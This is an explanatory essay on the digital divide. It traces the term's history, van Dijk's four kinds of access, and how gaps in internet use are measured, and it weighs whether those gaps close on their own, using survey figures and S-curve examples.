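# The digital divide: how access, motivation, skills and social position shaped who gained from computers and the internet, and what this suggests for generative AI

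## What the digital divide is and how the idea developed

The digital divide is inequality between people or groups in access to, use of, or benefit from digital technology. The phrase became common in the United States in the second half of the 1990s, when the internet was becoming a mass medium. People hoped the internet would widen access to education, good jobs and better health, and make information cheap for everyone. The sociologists DiMaggio and Hargittai (2001), in *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'*, describe how that euphoria faded once observers noticed that the groups going online were mostly those that already had more education, income and other resources.

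Concern about the digital divide has lasted, but the meaning of the phrase has changed. People first used it to describe differences in who had a connection, then in who knew how to use one, and later in who benefited from it. Under each meaning, a different set of people is disadvantaged, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish the three. Rosa is a 54-year-old office cleaner who left school at fifteen. She has a smartphone with a prepaid data plan but no computer. She needs help with her rent, and the housing office takes applications through its website. She fills in the first page of the form on her phone but gives up at the page that asks her to upload proof of income.

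### Haves and have-nots

The idea entered policy through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications. American policy had long pursued "universal service", or affordable telephone service for all, and officials judged progress by the share of households with a telephone. In 1994 NTIA contracted with the Census Bureau to add questions about computers and modems (the devices that then linked a computer to the telephone line) to a large national survey. NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* (1995) reported the results and described households that lacked a telephone, a computer or a modem as "have nots". NTIA looked beyond the telephone because, it wrote, "a personal computer and modem are rapidly becoming the keys to the vault".

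That first report did not use the term "digital divide". The term appeared in the subtitle of NTIA's *Falling Through the Net II* (1998), and *Falling Through the Net* (1999) formally defined it as "the divide between those with access to new technologies and those without". Larry Irving, who then ran NTIA, called the divide one of the country's leading economic and civil rights issues.

NTIA used the phrase in two ways, though. Its definition divides individual people or households into two categories, but elsewhere in the same report the divide is a disparity in rates between demographic groups. NTIA then labeled whole groups "information rich" (Whites, Asians and Pacific Islanders, people with higher incomes or more education, two-parent households) or "information poor" (the young, people with low incomes or little education, certain minorities, residents of rural areas and central cities),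 although every one of those groups contained both connected and unconnected households.

NTIA changed the theme of its next report, *Falling Through the Net* (2000), to "digital inclusion" because so many more people had come online. The report still treated the household as the traditional standard for access, but acknowledged that many connected households include people who never use the internet.

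NTIA would have counted Rosa as a have-not in its surveys because she has no computer at home and the 1999 survey did not track mobile phones. NTIA did remark that later surveys should include mobile phones if they came to replace fixed lines. Applying the 1999 definition to present technology would make her a "have", since she has a device and a connection, but neither classification takes her unfinished form into account.

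### Who coined the term

Nobody knows who coined the term "digital divide". Larry Irving often gets the credit, and the Internet Hall of Fame still gave it to him in *Larry Irving's 'Digital Divide' Thrust Into Spotlight Amid Pandemic* (2020), although he had disclaimed it long before. *Second thoughts* (Gunkel, 2003) reprints a message in which Irving wrote "I am certain I stole the term" and added that he was not certain from whom. His best guess was Jonathan Webber and Amy Harmon, two journalists who had been at the *Los Angeles Times*. But when Harmon used the phrase in a July 1996 article, she meant a difference of opinion over whether technology does more good or harm.

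Other early uses of the term were further from its later sense. In *digital divide*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) found that a newspaper's book reviewer used it in November 1995 for the quarrel between enthusiasts and sceptics. A month later it was used at a printing conference for the change from analog to digital equipment. The earliest example O'Toole knew of with a social meaning was a *New York Times* article of 29 January 1996 about two unequally equipped schools in Silicon Valley. Gunkel shows that Vice President Al Gore had used the term in a speech about schools by May of that year.

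Closer checking has undercut the case for several supposed inventors of the phrase. A correspondent told O'Toole that Lloyd Morrisett, a former president of the Markle Foundation whom some scholars had credited with the phrase, had searched his papers, found no trace of it and doubted that he had coined it. A quotation that seemed to date the phrase to 1994 is probably misdated, because O'Toole found the same remarks in a 1999 article. This evidence best fits Irving's own account, that NTIA adopted a phrase already in circulation, gave it a new meaning and made it famous. Gunkel dates NTIA's first use of the phrase to 1999, a year too late.

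### From connection to skills, use and benefits

The terms "haves" and "have-nots" sort everyone into just two groups. Gunkel illustrates the difficulty with cases from the researcher Mark Warschauer. A professor in Los Angeles has a fast connection in her office. A student in Seoul goes to an internet café. A rural activist in Indonesia has no computer or phone line, but her colleagues download what she needs. Any single line dividing these people would be arbitrary. The Benton Foundation, which ran a large online resource on the subject, still used two groups but defined them by whether people could use the new tools effectively. By that definition, Rosa is among those who cannot, whether or not she has a phone.

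DiMaggio and Hargittai wanted to give up the line between people with and without access. They traced it to American telephone policy, which had treated a telephone as something a household either has or lacks. That view suited the early internet, when few people were connected. If nearly everyone gets online, access can no longer add much to inequality because it hardly varies, but what people gain from the internet may still vary a great deal. The internet has far more uses than a telephone, and many of them depend on good equipment, know-how and someone to ask for help. DiMaggio and Hargittai pointed to research on schooling, where scholars first counted who attended high school and college and then, as attendance rose, studied differences among students, such as class size or access to elite universities.

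For these differences among people already online they proposed the name "digital inequality", and they listed five things to study:

- equipment, including the speed of the connection
- autonomy, meaning where and when a person can go online and whether anyone restricts or monitors it
- skill
- social support
- the purposes for which a person uses the technology

In 2001 this was a research programme with hypotheses to test, and it was presented that way. One hypothesis was that a poor connection holds users back in two ways. Some sites don't work, and the experience is so tiresome that users spend less time online and learn less. This approach would describe Rosa's circumstances instead of giving her a label. She has a small screen, a data allowance that runs out, and perhaps nobody at home who has done this before.

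Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, gave the wider idea of the divide a lasting name. She used "second-level digital divide" to mean differences in online skill among people who already use the internet, and she measured them by setting 54 users search tasks. She defined skill as the ability to find information on the web efficiently and effectively, which is narrower than what later researchers tested. Hargittai (2003), in *The Digital Divide and What To Do About It*, explains the reasoning by comparison with literacy. Literacy once meant being able to sign one's name, but nobody would now call a person literate who could do only that, and a signature is little help with a job application form. Other researchers have extended the second level to include what people do online. *From the Digital Divide to the Democratic Divide*, an article on political uses of the web, defines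 the second level by use and treats skills and motivation as causes.

Researchers studied the benefits of internet use last. DiMaggio and Hargittai had expected users to differ in what they gained from the internet, but five years later van Dijk's *Digital divide research, achievements and shortcomings* (2006) still listed the consequences of the divide among the topics researchers had neglected. Work on this question later came to be called "third level". The first-level divide now usually means inequality in having the technology, the second-level divide inequality in skills and use, and the third-level divide inequality in the benefits people get from use.

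Rosa has a phone, so on a generous reading she is on the favoured side at the first level, but she abandoned the form, which puts her behind at the second. Her place at the third depends on what happens next. If the claim lapses, she loses money that a more skilled applicant would have received. If her niece fills in the form for her, she gets the same money as anyone else, but her skills don't improve. If the housing office also takes paper forms, she may lose nothing. The Dutch communication scholar Jan van Dijk argued more generally, in *A Framework for Digital Divide Research*, that digital exclusion leads to social exclusion only where the older media no longer suffice. When he wrote, he thought nobody had yet demonstrated that. An office that accepts claims only through its website would meet his condition for that one service.

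### Van Dijk's four kinds of access

Van Dijk keeps the word "access" but applies it to the whole process by which a person takes up a technology, and he distinguishes four kinds of access.

Motivational access is the wish to have the technology and be connected. In earlier work he called it "mental access" and attributed its absence to lack of interest, anxiety about computers and the unattractiveness of the technology. Physical access is having the device and the connection. He often uses the wider term "material access", which also includes subscriptions and accounts. Skills access is the ability to operate hardware and software, to search for, select and judge information, and to use that information for one's own goals, including a better position in society. Usage access is actual use, which he would measure by time spent, the range of applications, connection speed and how far people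 create things as well as consume them.

Van Dijk puts the kinds of access in this order because each is necessary for the next. A person who sees no point in a computer will not buy one, a person without one has nothing to practise on, and a person who cannot work it will not do much with it. He adds that motivation, equipment and skills together still do not guarantee use. As an innovation spreads through a society, he argues, the main obstacle shifts from wanting and having it to skills and use, so a government that only provides connections will be unprepared for the later problems. The process also repeats. When broadband arrived, people who had already been through the whole sequence with slower connections had to return to an earlier stage, though van Dijk notes that this need not be the first, and people with higher incomes and more education again led the way.

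The scheme helps diagnose Rosa's problem. She wants the rent support enough to have opened the form, and she has a phone, so she probably lacks one of several skills. She may not know how to photograph a payslip and attach it, or she may not be able to tell which document counts as proof of income. A free laptop would solve neither problem, and each calls for different help.

The order is less strict than it looks in a diagram. Van Dijk reports that people learn digital skills more by trial and error than in courses, so using the technology builds skill as well as requiring it. Motivation need not come first either. Rosa might dislike doing anything official on a phone but have no choice. Van Dijk cited one statistical study as confirming the sequence, but it was still in preparation when he wrote. It is safer to treat the four kinds as a list of things that can go wrong than as stages everyone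 goes through in order.

### Socio-economic status

Researchers looking for the causes of these differences start with socio-economic status, a person's position by education, income and occupation. Van Dijk calls these three highly correlated, but DiMaggio and Hargittai place income, education and white-collar work among characteristics that are only weakly or moderately correlated. A doctoral student, for example, has a lot of education but little money.

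Income, education and occupation are worth separating because they can affect people's use of computers and the internet in different ways. Income pays for devices and connections. In a Dutch survey from 2000 that van Dijk summarises, it was the strongest predictor of physical access, followed by age and then education. Education seems to matter more once people have access, since those with high traditional literacy also had high digital information skills. Some jobs involve using a computer all day, whatever they pay. DiMaggio and Hargittai imagine a Hispanic office worker in a rural area who learns to use the internet at work and then helps relatives without such jobs get online.

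NTIA ran into this problem in its first report. It could show that poor, minority and less educated households were all less likely to have computers, but it admitted that it could not tell whether these were the same people. The answer matters for policy because a subsidy helps only where money is the obstacle. Rosa's case alone could not settle the question, since her pay, her schooling and her job could each explain her difficulties. Better pay might have bought her a laptop. More years at school might have made the form's wording easier, and in an office job she would probably have attached documents every week.

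## What counts as access and how a gap is measured

Physical access depends on having a device and a connection and on their quality and upkeep, but surveys seldom measure all of that. Surveyors usually ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a household has the internet, then compare the share of yes answers in two groups and call the difference a gap. The result depends on how the question is worded and how the groups are compared, and the same figures can support opposite conclusions.

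NTIA's survey series illustrates this well because NTIA published enough detail for others to repeat its calculations. For the 1999 report, the Census Bureau interviewed 48,000 households. Interviewers visited homes rather than relying on the telephone, so they also reached households without a phone. The series on home internet begins in 1997. Before that, the Census Bureau had asked about modems, which a household could own without being online.

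### Home internet in the United States in 1998

NTIA's *Household Access*, the first part of the 1999 report, found that 26.2% of American households had the internet at home in 1998, up from 18.6% a year earlier. The rate was 48.9% among households with a college degree and 3.1% among those with only elementary schooling. For computers, the rates were 68.7% and 7.9%. The gap between these groups was therefore larger for computers in percentage points (60.8 against 45.8), but larger for the internet as a ratio (nearly sixteen to one, against nearly nine to one).

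Households with incomes over $75,000 were more than seven times as likely to have home internet as those under $10,000. The gap was even wider when location was included, with 62.0% of urban households above $75,000 online but only 2.9% of rural households with $5,000 to $9,999. The poorest bracket, under $5,000, was slightly more likely to be online than the one above it. NTIA suspected that this bracket contained many students, whose low incomes are a poor guide to their education or prospects.

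Among Asian and Pacific Islander households, 36.0% had the internet, compared with 29.8% of White, 12.6% of Hispanic and 11.2% of Black households. NTIA could now partly separate race from income, which it could not do in 1995. Among two-parent households earning less than $35,000, White households were nearly three times as likely as Black households to have the internet, and nearly four times as likely as Hispanic households. In NTIA's 2000 report, Black and Hispanic households were still below the national average, and NTIA attributed about half of each gap to differences in income and education.

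### How one gap both widened and narrowed

NTIA wrote in 1999 that the digital divide had become a "racial ravine". Part of its evidence was that the gap in home internet access between White and Black households had grown by more than a third in one year. That figure is correct, but it depends on measuring the gap in percentage points.

NTIA reported that home internet access had grown since 1997 by 40.5% among White households and 45.4% among Black households. Dividing the later White rate of 29.8% by 1.405 gives a 1997 rate of about 21.2%, and dividing the later Black rate of 11.2% by 1.454 gives about 7.7%. These four rates are enough to calculate every common measure of the gap.

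| | 1997 | 1998 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White households with home internet | 21.2% | 29.8% | up |
| Black households with home internet | 7.7% | 11.2% | up |
| Percentage-point gap | 13.5 | 18.6 | wider |
| Ratio of the White rate to the Black rate | 2.75 | 2.66 | narrower |
| Odds ratio | 3.23 | 3.37 | slightly wider |

The percentage-point gap is one rate minus the other. An official needs it to work out how many connections to pay for. In 1998, another 18.6 of every 100 Black households would have had to go online to match the White rate. But this gap is almost certain to grow when a technology is new. If both groups' rates had grown by 40.5% from 1997, the gap would have reached 19.0 points. To keep it at the 1997 level of 13.5 points, the Black rate would have had to more than double in a single year, from 7.7% to 16.3%.

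The ratio is one group's rate divided by the other's, and it shows how many times as likely one group is to be online as the other. Its weakness is that whether the gap appears to widen or narrow can depend on whether one counts the people who are online or those who are offline. Black households were 1.17 times as likely as White households to lack home internet in 1997 and 1.26 times as likely in 1998, so the gap widened by this measure, although the ratio for having home internet narrowed over the same period.

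The odds ratio avoids that problem. The odds are the number of households with the internet divided by the number without it. In 1998 they were 29.8 to 70.2 for White households, or about 0.42, and 11.2 to 88.8 for Black households, or about 0.13. Dividing the first by the second, before rounding, gives an odds ratio of 3.37. Counting offline households instead inverts the ratio but does not change whether the gap is growing. The odds ratio also suits technologies that spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. If two groups follow the same logistic curve (the standard S-shape) and one starts later, the odds ratio between them stays constant while the percentage-point gap first grows and then shrinks. The drawback is that readers misunderstand the odds ratio. White households were 2.66 times as likely as Black households to be online, not 3.37 times as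 likely.

Sampling error alone could explain the changes in the ratio and the odds ratio if about one in eight of the sampled households was Black, but it could not explain the five-point rise in the point gap. The fairest summary is that Black households fell further behind in percentage points, while their relative disadvantage hardly changed. NTIA took a similar view in the introduction to its 2000 report, writing that there was "more than one way to interpret the results", since groups with low rates were gaining fewer percentage points but their rates were growing proportionally faster.

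The same choice still affects how people report gaps. In 2026 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, published figures for low- and middle-income countries. According to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, 74% of men and 65% of women there use mobile internet, a gap of 9 percentage points. TechTrendsKE's *810 Million Women Still Offline as Mobile Gender Gap Persists, GSMA Warns* (2026) describes women as 12% less likely than men to use it, which is 9 divided by 74. The same rates also make women about 35% more likely than men to be non-users. The headline of GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* uses a head count, for which the equivalent figure for men is 595 million.

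All of those are accurate, but they are easy to confuse. TechTrendsKE also writes that rural women are two to three times less likely than men to be connected. TelecomLead reports that the gender gap is two to three times wider in rural areas than in urban ones, which is a much weaker claim. If urban women were 10% less likely than urban men to be online, rural women would be 20% to 30% less likely than rural men. TelecomLead's version fits much better with the overall gaps of 25% and 26% that both articles give for the worst-affected regions.

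### Current figures for the United States

Pew Research Center, which surveys individual adults, found in the first half of 2026 that 97% of Americans use the internet, up from 52% in 2000, and that 78% subscribe to broadband at home. Among people with household incomes under $30,000, 91% use the internet and 57% have home broadband, compared with 99% and 92% of those with household incomes of $100,000 or more. The gap between these income groups is therefore 8 percentage points if access means using the internet at all and 35 points if it means having broadband at home.

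Pew's long series also shows why the choice of measure matters once nearly everyone is online. In 2000, 34% of people with incomes under $30,000 used the internet, against 81% of those with $75,000 or more. That gap of 47 points has since shrunk to 8. But the poorer group was about three and a half times as likely as the richer group to be offline in 2000, and it is now about nine times as likely. The current multiple is uncertain because the richer group's offline rate is rounded to 1%, so the true figure could be six or well over fifteen. The income groups have also changed. Pew's top bracket now starts at $100,000, and after 26 years of inflation, people with incomes below $30,000 are a poorer group than they were in 2000. Being offline has become much rarer, and it seems to be more concentrated among the poor.

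Counting homes gives different results from counting people. CircleID's *Who Uses the Internet* compares Pew's 78% with past reports from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, that as many as 88% of homes have broadband. The figures differ partly because Pew counts people. A count of homes gives a home with one resident the same weight as a home with six, and there is no agreed way to treat second homes and abandoned ones. NTIA found in 2000 that the share of people in connected households who never go online also varies from group to group, so a gap between households can differ from the gap between the people in them.

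NTIA's question has changed considerably since 1998. In its draft of the November 2025 survey, NTIA (2025) asks which devices people have access to and have used at least occasionally in the past six months, whether at home, work, school, a library or "any other place". Someone who occasionally borrows a laptop at the library would count as a laptop user. The question is a sensible way to find out whom the technology reaches, but a poor way to find out who can use a device whenever they need one, for example to complete a long form in the evening.

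### No network, or a network and no use

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and that 2 billion are offline. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries, and 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas. ITU revises these estimates. It first put the number of people offline in 2025 at 2.2 billion and has since lowered that to 2.1 billion. Comparing the 2026 figure with the original 2025 figure would suggest a fall of 200 million, but about half of that comes from the revision.

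In September 2026 GSMA gave a much larger number, 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet. ITU counts anyone who uses the internet, while GSMA counts only the 4.8 billion people who use mobile internet on a device of their own. A woman who goes online only on her husband's phone is therefore a user in ITU's count but not in GSMA's. *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge*, an Indiantelevision.com article on GSMA's previous report, put the number of people who get online through shared phones at 710 million, about half of the difference between the two totals. People who use only a computer would account for some of the rest.

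GSMA's figures are more useful for separating non-users who have no mobile broadband network from those who live within reach of one. Of the 3.4 billion non-users it counts, 3.1 billion are within reach of a network and about 300 million, roughly 4% of the world's population, are not. In poorer countries, mobile coverage is a close guide to whether any connection is available, since mobile made up 84% of broadband connections there in 2024, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025).

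GSMA uses "usage gap" for the 3.1 billion people who have mobile internet coverage but don't use it. Researchers on the digital divide use the same term for differences between social groups in what they do with a technology they all have, so "covered non-users" is clearer. New masts would help these people only by making service better or cheaper. Most of them own no device that can go online, so they lack physical access despite being covered. Cost is only one of the reasons people stay offline.

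The share of covered non-users can also grow while mobile internet use rises. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that the share of Africans without coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while the share of covered non-users rose by nearly 20 points to 64%. The same figures imply that the share using mobile internet rose from roughly 15% to 27%. The share of covered non-users grew because most people who gained coverage had not started using it. Among Africans with coverage, the proportion not using mobile internet fell from about three-quarters to 70%. Progress since then has been slow. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*, which covers GSMA's 2026 index for the continent, gives 92% with coverage and 28% using mobile internet on their own device.

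### Shared, slow and interrupted access

All these counts treat everyone online as equally well connected. Rosa, with only her smartphone, is one of Pew's 97%, and ITU and GSMA would also count her as a user. If she has no home broadband, she is in the group Pew calls "smartphone dependent". *What we know about internet use, smartphone ownership and digital divides* (McClain and Bishop, 2026) puts this group at 16% of US adults in 2025, twice the share in 2013. It included 34% of people with household incomes under $30,000 and 4% of those with $100,000 or more.

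A phone is still very useful. The National Lifeline Association, an industry group, surveyed subscribers to Lifeline, a US programme that makes phone and internet service cheaper for people with low incomes. In the association's *2026 Annual Subscriber Survey Results*, 66% of respondents used the service for medical appointments by phone or video and to order medication. The association has an interest in showing that the programme matters, and its figures do not compare these subscribers with people who also have a computer. They do suggest that a phone is enough for some important tasks, although Rosa's trouble began when she had to attach a document.

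Sharing also limits access. A family with one laptop will tell a survey that it has a computer, but if two children have homework and a parent is applying for jobs, each can use the laptop for only part of the evening.

Speed and data limits vary even more than ownership. NTIA first asked about high-speed connections in 2000 and found large differences by income. ITU estimates that 5G, the fastest widely used generation of mobile network, now covers 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income countries. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 20 gigabytes of data a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones, where a few hours of video would use that up. Prices suggest that low demand is not the only reason for low use. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average national income per person, and a larger share for people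 who earn less than the average. A common affordability target is 2%.

People who get online can also lose their access. The American communication scholar Amy Gonzales uses the term "technology maintenance" for the continuing effort of keeping a device and a connection working. In her account, many poor Americans get online but keep dropping off because a phone breaks, a bill goes unpaid or the prepaid data runs out. Buying a phone is therefore only the first cost. GSMA reported in September 2026 that an entry-level handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of their average monthly income at the end of 2025, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. A cracked screen can keep someone on that income offline for months. Handset prices have risen since then because AI data centres have driven up the cost of memory chips.

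Most surveys miss lapses in access because they ask about the present. Pew's figure for home broadband has stayed between 78% and 80% since 2023. The same people may have had broadband throughout, or several million may have lost it while a similar number signed up. NTIA partly addressed this in 2000, when it reported why some households with computers had given up the internet. To measure lapses properly, a surveyor would have to follow the same people over time, or ask respondents how many days in the past year they had been cut off.

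## The argument that the gap closes by itself

Figures from a single year cannot show whether a gap between two groups is a delay or a lasting disadvantage. Norris (2001), a political scientist at Harvard, contrasted two forecasts in *Understanding the Digital Divide*, a chapter of her book on the subject. Under normalization, the first groups to adopt a technology are ahead for a while, then their demand slows, prices fall and everyone else catches up. Under stratification, groups that were already well connected by older means keep their lead. Norris leaned towards the second. Coppock's (2003) review of the book reports its conclusion that internet use largely reflects older patterns of inequality.

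If normalization is right, a government that pays to connect people mostly gets them online a few years earlier than they would have anyway.

### The case for waiting

The American sociologist Everett Rogers supplied the theory behind normalization in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. He argued that new products and practices tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, from a few innovators through the majority to the people he called laggards. DiMaggio and Cohen explain the shape through prices in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities*. Everyone has a maximum price they would pay, and most people's is somewhere in the middle of the range. Each wave of buyers lets manufacturers produce more and charge less, which brings in the next, larger wave, until few non-buyers remain. The process is stronger for telephones or email, because each new user is one more person to contact,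 so non-users become willing to pay more as the price falls.

*Re-Examining the Digital Divide* (Compaine, 2000) applied this reasoning to the United States in detail. Its precedents were radio, television and the video recorder, which reached nearly every home without a large public programme. The first television sets cost 3.6 weeks of average earnings, and by the late 1990s a far better set cost less than four days' pay. The price of personal computers was falling faster, by nearly 23% a year between 1996 and 1998. Early buyers pay more per unit, so in Compaine's view they subsidise later ones without anyone having to organise it. He could also point to the gender gap in internet use, which had already closed. Over two-thirds of users were male in the mid-1990s, but by 2000 slightly more than half were women. He recommended waiting until the adoption curves flattened, which he expected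 before 2010, and then seeing who still lacked access.

Official figures soon pointed the same way. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Nation Online* (2002), the successor to NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* reports, found that internet use had grown by 25% a year since 1998 among people with household incomes under $15,000, but by 11% among those with $75,000 or more. It also calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every income group has its proportional share of users and approaches 1 when a tiny group has them all. For home internet use the coefficient fell from 0.361 in 1998 to 0.254 in 2001. (The choice of measure matters here too. If one counts the people who did not use the internet at home, the same method gives a coefficient that rose from about 0.10 to 0.20.)

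The best-known phrase from this side of the debate came from Michael Powell, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission in 2001. When reporters asked him about the digital divide that February, he replied that there was also a "Mercedes divide" and that he couldn't afford a Mercedes. In the fuller quotation in Broadcasting & Cable's *Democracy digitized*, Powell also called the digital divide an important social issue, but he did not want it to justify the "socialization" of network building. *Powell not a crusader against Digital Divide* (Gregson, 2001) reports that he also refused to equate closing the divide with universal service.

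Compaine's comparison of the internet with television predicts that the gap will close. Powell's comparison with a Mercedes undercuts that prediction, because most people never get a Mercedes. If the internet were like one, the gap would last, and the case for leaving it alone would have to be that nobody needs the internet, just as nobody needs a luxury car.

### Two S-curves four years apart

A small calculation shows how much normalization can explain. Suppose two groups adopt a technology along the same logistic curve, with the late group four years behind the early one. The share of a group with the technology is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5t)), where t is the number of years since the group passed 50%. The growth rate of 0.5 means that the odds of having the technology rise by about 65% each year. In the last column of the table, the only change is that adoption in the late group levels off at 80%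 instead of 100%.

| Year | Early group | Late group | Gap in points | Gap if the late group levels off at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 52 |
| 10 | 95% | 73% | 22 | 37 |
| 14 | 99% | 95% | 4 | 23 |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 20 |

With identical curves, the gap more than quadruples in six years and then almost disappears, although nothing about the two groups has changed. A widening gap is therefore not evidence against normalization. This weakens one part of the argument in *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon* (van Dijk and Hacker, 2003), which showed that gaps in computer ownership by income, education and age grew in the United States and the Netherlands through the 1980s and 1990s, as did the gap by ethnicity in the United States. Two identical S-curves, one starting later than the other, would have produced the same growth.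 Van Dijk and Hacker also accepted that these gaps would at least partly close as the leading groups ran out of people without computers.

The last column shows the difficulty for the other side. The two scenarios are indistinguishable in year 0 and differ by only six points in year 6, which an observer who didn't know the ceiling could attribute to a slightly longer delay. Anyone who calls the problem temporary at that stage is assuming the same ceiling for both groups. By year 20 the delay no longer adds to the gap, but a fifth of the late group still lacks the technology.

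Van Dijk and Hacker's main objections concern matters that the curves leave out. For a gap to close by itself in any sense that matters, four things have to be true:

- The groups differ only in timing.
- Prices keep falling until nearly everyone can pay.
- Arriving late costs people little.
- The technology stands still long enough for late adopters to catch up.

### Whether groups differ only in timing

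If one group adopts later than another but at the same pace, the odds ratio stays constant, at 7.4 in the example above. A rising odds ratio means that the late group is also slower, and a falling one means that it is catching up faster than a delay alone would imply. *A Nation Online* gives rates of internet use at any location, mostly over dial-up, and the odds ratios can be calculated from these rates.

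| Groups compared | December 1998 | September 2001 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Males and females | 34.2% and 31.4% | 53.9% and 53.8% | 1.1, then 1.0 |
| White and Black | 37.6% and 19.0% | 59.9% and 39.8% | 2.6, then 2.3 |
| Education beyond a bachelor's degree and less than high school | 66.4% and 4.2% | 83.7% and 12.8% | 45, then 35 |
| Income of $75,000 or more and under $15,000 | 58.9% and 13.7% | 78.9% and 25.0% | 9.0, then 11.2 |

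For sex, race and education, the lagging group did at least as well as expected if it were following the same path, only later. For income it did worse. The poorest people started later and also progressed more slowly, even though the Commerce Department correctly reported that their use was growing fastest. The income result is only suggestive, because the comparison covers less than three years and the income brackets did not contain the same people throughout.

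DiMaggio and Cohen tracked differences in internet use by education over a similar period, holding income, race and occupation constant. The odds of being online were almost ten times as high for college graduates as for people without a high-school degree in 1997, and nearly nine times as high in 2001. They treated this as persistent inequality, in contrast with television, where the difference between people with and without college had vanished by 1957. But the odds ratio would also barely change if less educated people were adopting the internet in the same way, only later, so these figures are consistent with the gap either closing or persisting.

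Later evidence supports normalization, at least for going online at all. DiMaggio and Cohen expected internet adoption to level off below television's because of the monthly fee. Nearly all American adults now go online, and the gap Pew measures between income groups has shrunk to 8 percentage points. Still, adoption can seem for years to have reached a limit when it has not. In *The Evolution of the Digital Divide*, van Dijk reports that 9% of the Dutch did not use the internet in 2011 and that only 7.3% of those non-users were willing ever to do so. He concludes that the country had reached a hard core of people who would be very difficult to persuade.

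### Whether prices keep falling

The home computer is the best case for this premise. By the late 1990s a machine that could go online cost about $600, or 1.4 weeks of average earnings. Colour televisions did not become that affordable until the mid-1980s. Van Dijk and Hacker replied that computers go out of date faster than other media and need new software and accessories, so a poor household has to keep spending. Both points are right. The price of a given machine fell sharply, but people needed increasingly capable machines, and the price of those fell more slowly. Falling prices are not guaranteed either, and handset prices have recently risen.

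Monthly fees are a harder problem. A television set is free to use once someone has bought it, but a telephone also has a monthly charge. DiMaggio and Cohen note that the telephone took half a century to reach 90% of American households, despite a federal policy of universal service, while radio spread quickly. Cable television, which also had a monthly charge, spread slowly in the same years that the video recorder spread quickly.

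Compaine conceded that fees had limited the spread of telephones and cable. About 6% of American households still had no wired telephone in 1999, although subsidies could bring basic service down to $4 or $5 a month. In interviews he cites from a poor neighbourhood of Camden, New Jersey, some households without a phone said they feared running up long-distance bills. Cheap basic service did not help them much if they could not control what they spent on calls.

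He answered that the internet would escape the problem because advertising-supported companies were offering free connections. *A Review of The Digital Divide*, which discusses the book he edited, notes that companies had already abandoned free access as a business model when the book came out. Dial-up prices fell for heavy users. Twenty hours a month cost about $47 under the typical tariff before 1996 and $19.95 under the flat rate that AT&T introduced that year. After that, the price mostly stayed near $20. Three years at that rate came to $720, more than the $600 computer. Broadband cost more, at $30 to $50 a month in Compaine's list for 1999 and 2000.

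The premise therefore holds for computers but not for telephones. It holds for dial-up only in the first few years, and early broadband raised the price of what people came to regard as a normal connection.

### Whether arriving late costs people little

Even when both groups follow identical adoption curves, the group that starts later spends more time without the technology. In the example, the yearly gaps sum to four extra years for its average member. That is a small loss if the technology is television, but a pupil could go through all of high school without a computer.

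Late buyers also benefit from waiting, because computers get better and cheaper. Compaine gives the example of American schools, where the share with internet access rose between 1997 and 1999 from 59% to 84% in the poorest group and from 78% to 94% in the richest. He suggests that the poorer schools, having bought later, got better machines for less money than the first buyers. This seems right for home computers too, at least as far as the equipment is concerned.

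Van Dijk and Hacker argue that information is different because it is partly a "positional good", one whose value depends on having it before other people do. A job advertisement is worth most to the first applicants who see it. Van Dijk later described how a head start might grow. The dominant group adopts a technology first and uses the advantage to gain power over the other group. For example, boys take over a technical toy, girls leave it to them, and the boys' extra practice eventually becomes a claim to technical jobs. This is plausible, but neither work measures how much a head start helps. The American gender gap in internet use disappeared, so a lead in access need not last. That doesn't show whether men kept an advantage in skills or jobs.

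Being without a technology can also become a greater disadvantage as it spreads. Few people missed the telephone when hardly anyone had one. Once almost everyone did, people without a phone were in what DiMaggio and Cohen call "social and labor-market limbo". The network effect that Compaine expected to draw people in also makes life harder for those still outside. Rosa's housing office would not have dropped paper forms when a tenth of its applicants were online, but it might when nine-tenths are. The remaining non-users can therefore be worse off in year 14 of the example, when the gap is 4 points, than they were in year 6, when it was 46.

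### Whether the technology stands still

A household that got its first telephone line decades after its neighbours could make the same calls as they could. The same is not true of computers and the internet, and this is van Dijk and Hacker's central criticism of the S-curve. They call it a demarcation problem, because whoever draws the curve must first decide what counts as the same technology. By Compaine's own figures, an Apple II+ cost about $3,000 in 1981, and a machine with 2,000 times the memory cost $1,700 in 2000. A curve of "computer ownership" counts a household that still had the Apple the same as one that had just bought the newer machine.

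Replacement is a problem for the normalization argument. Suppose a better version appears six years after the original and spreads along the same pair of curves. In year 12, the gap in the old version is back down to 10 points, and the gap in the new one is at its 46-point peak. Both gaps will close, but the late group is always four years behind in adopting the current version. Shorter intervals between versions leave less time to catch up, which is one reason to be careful about applying the internet's history to AI models that companies replace within months.

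Compaine also wrote that the divide "may be a moving target", since its meaning had gone from computers to internet access to broadband. His complaint about the changing definition is fair if the older technology still does what people need. DiMaggio and Cohen give a reason to think it did not. By about 2001, websites relied so heavily on graphics and large files that many services were hard to use without a fast connection, and people who had caught up by getting dial-up were falling behind again.

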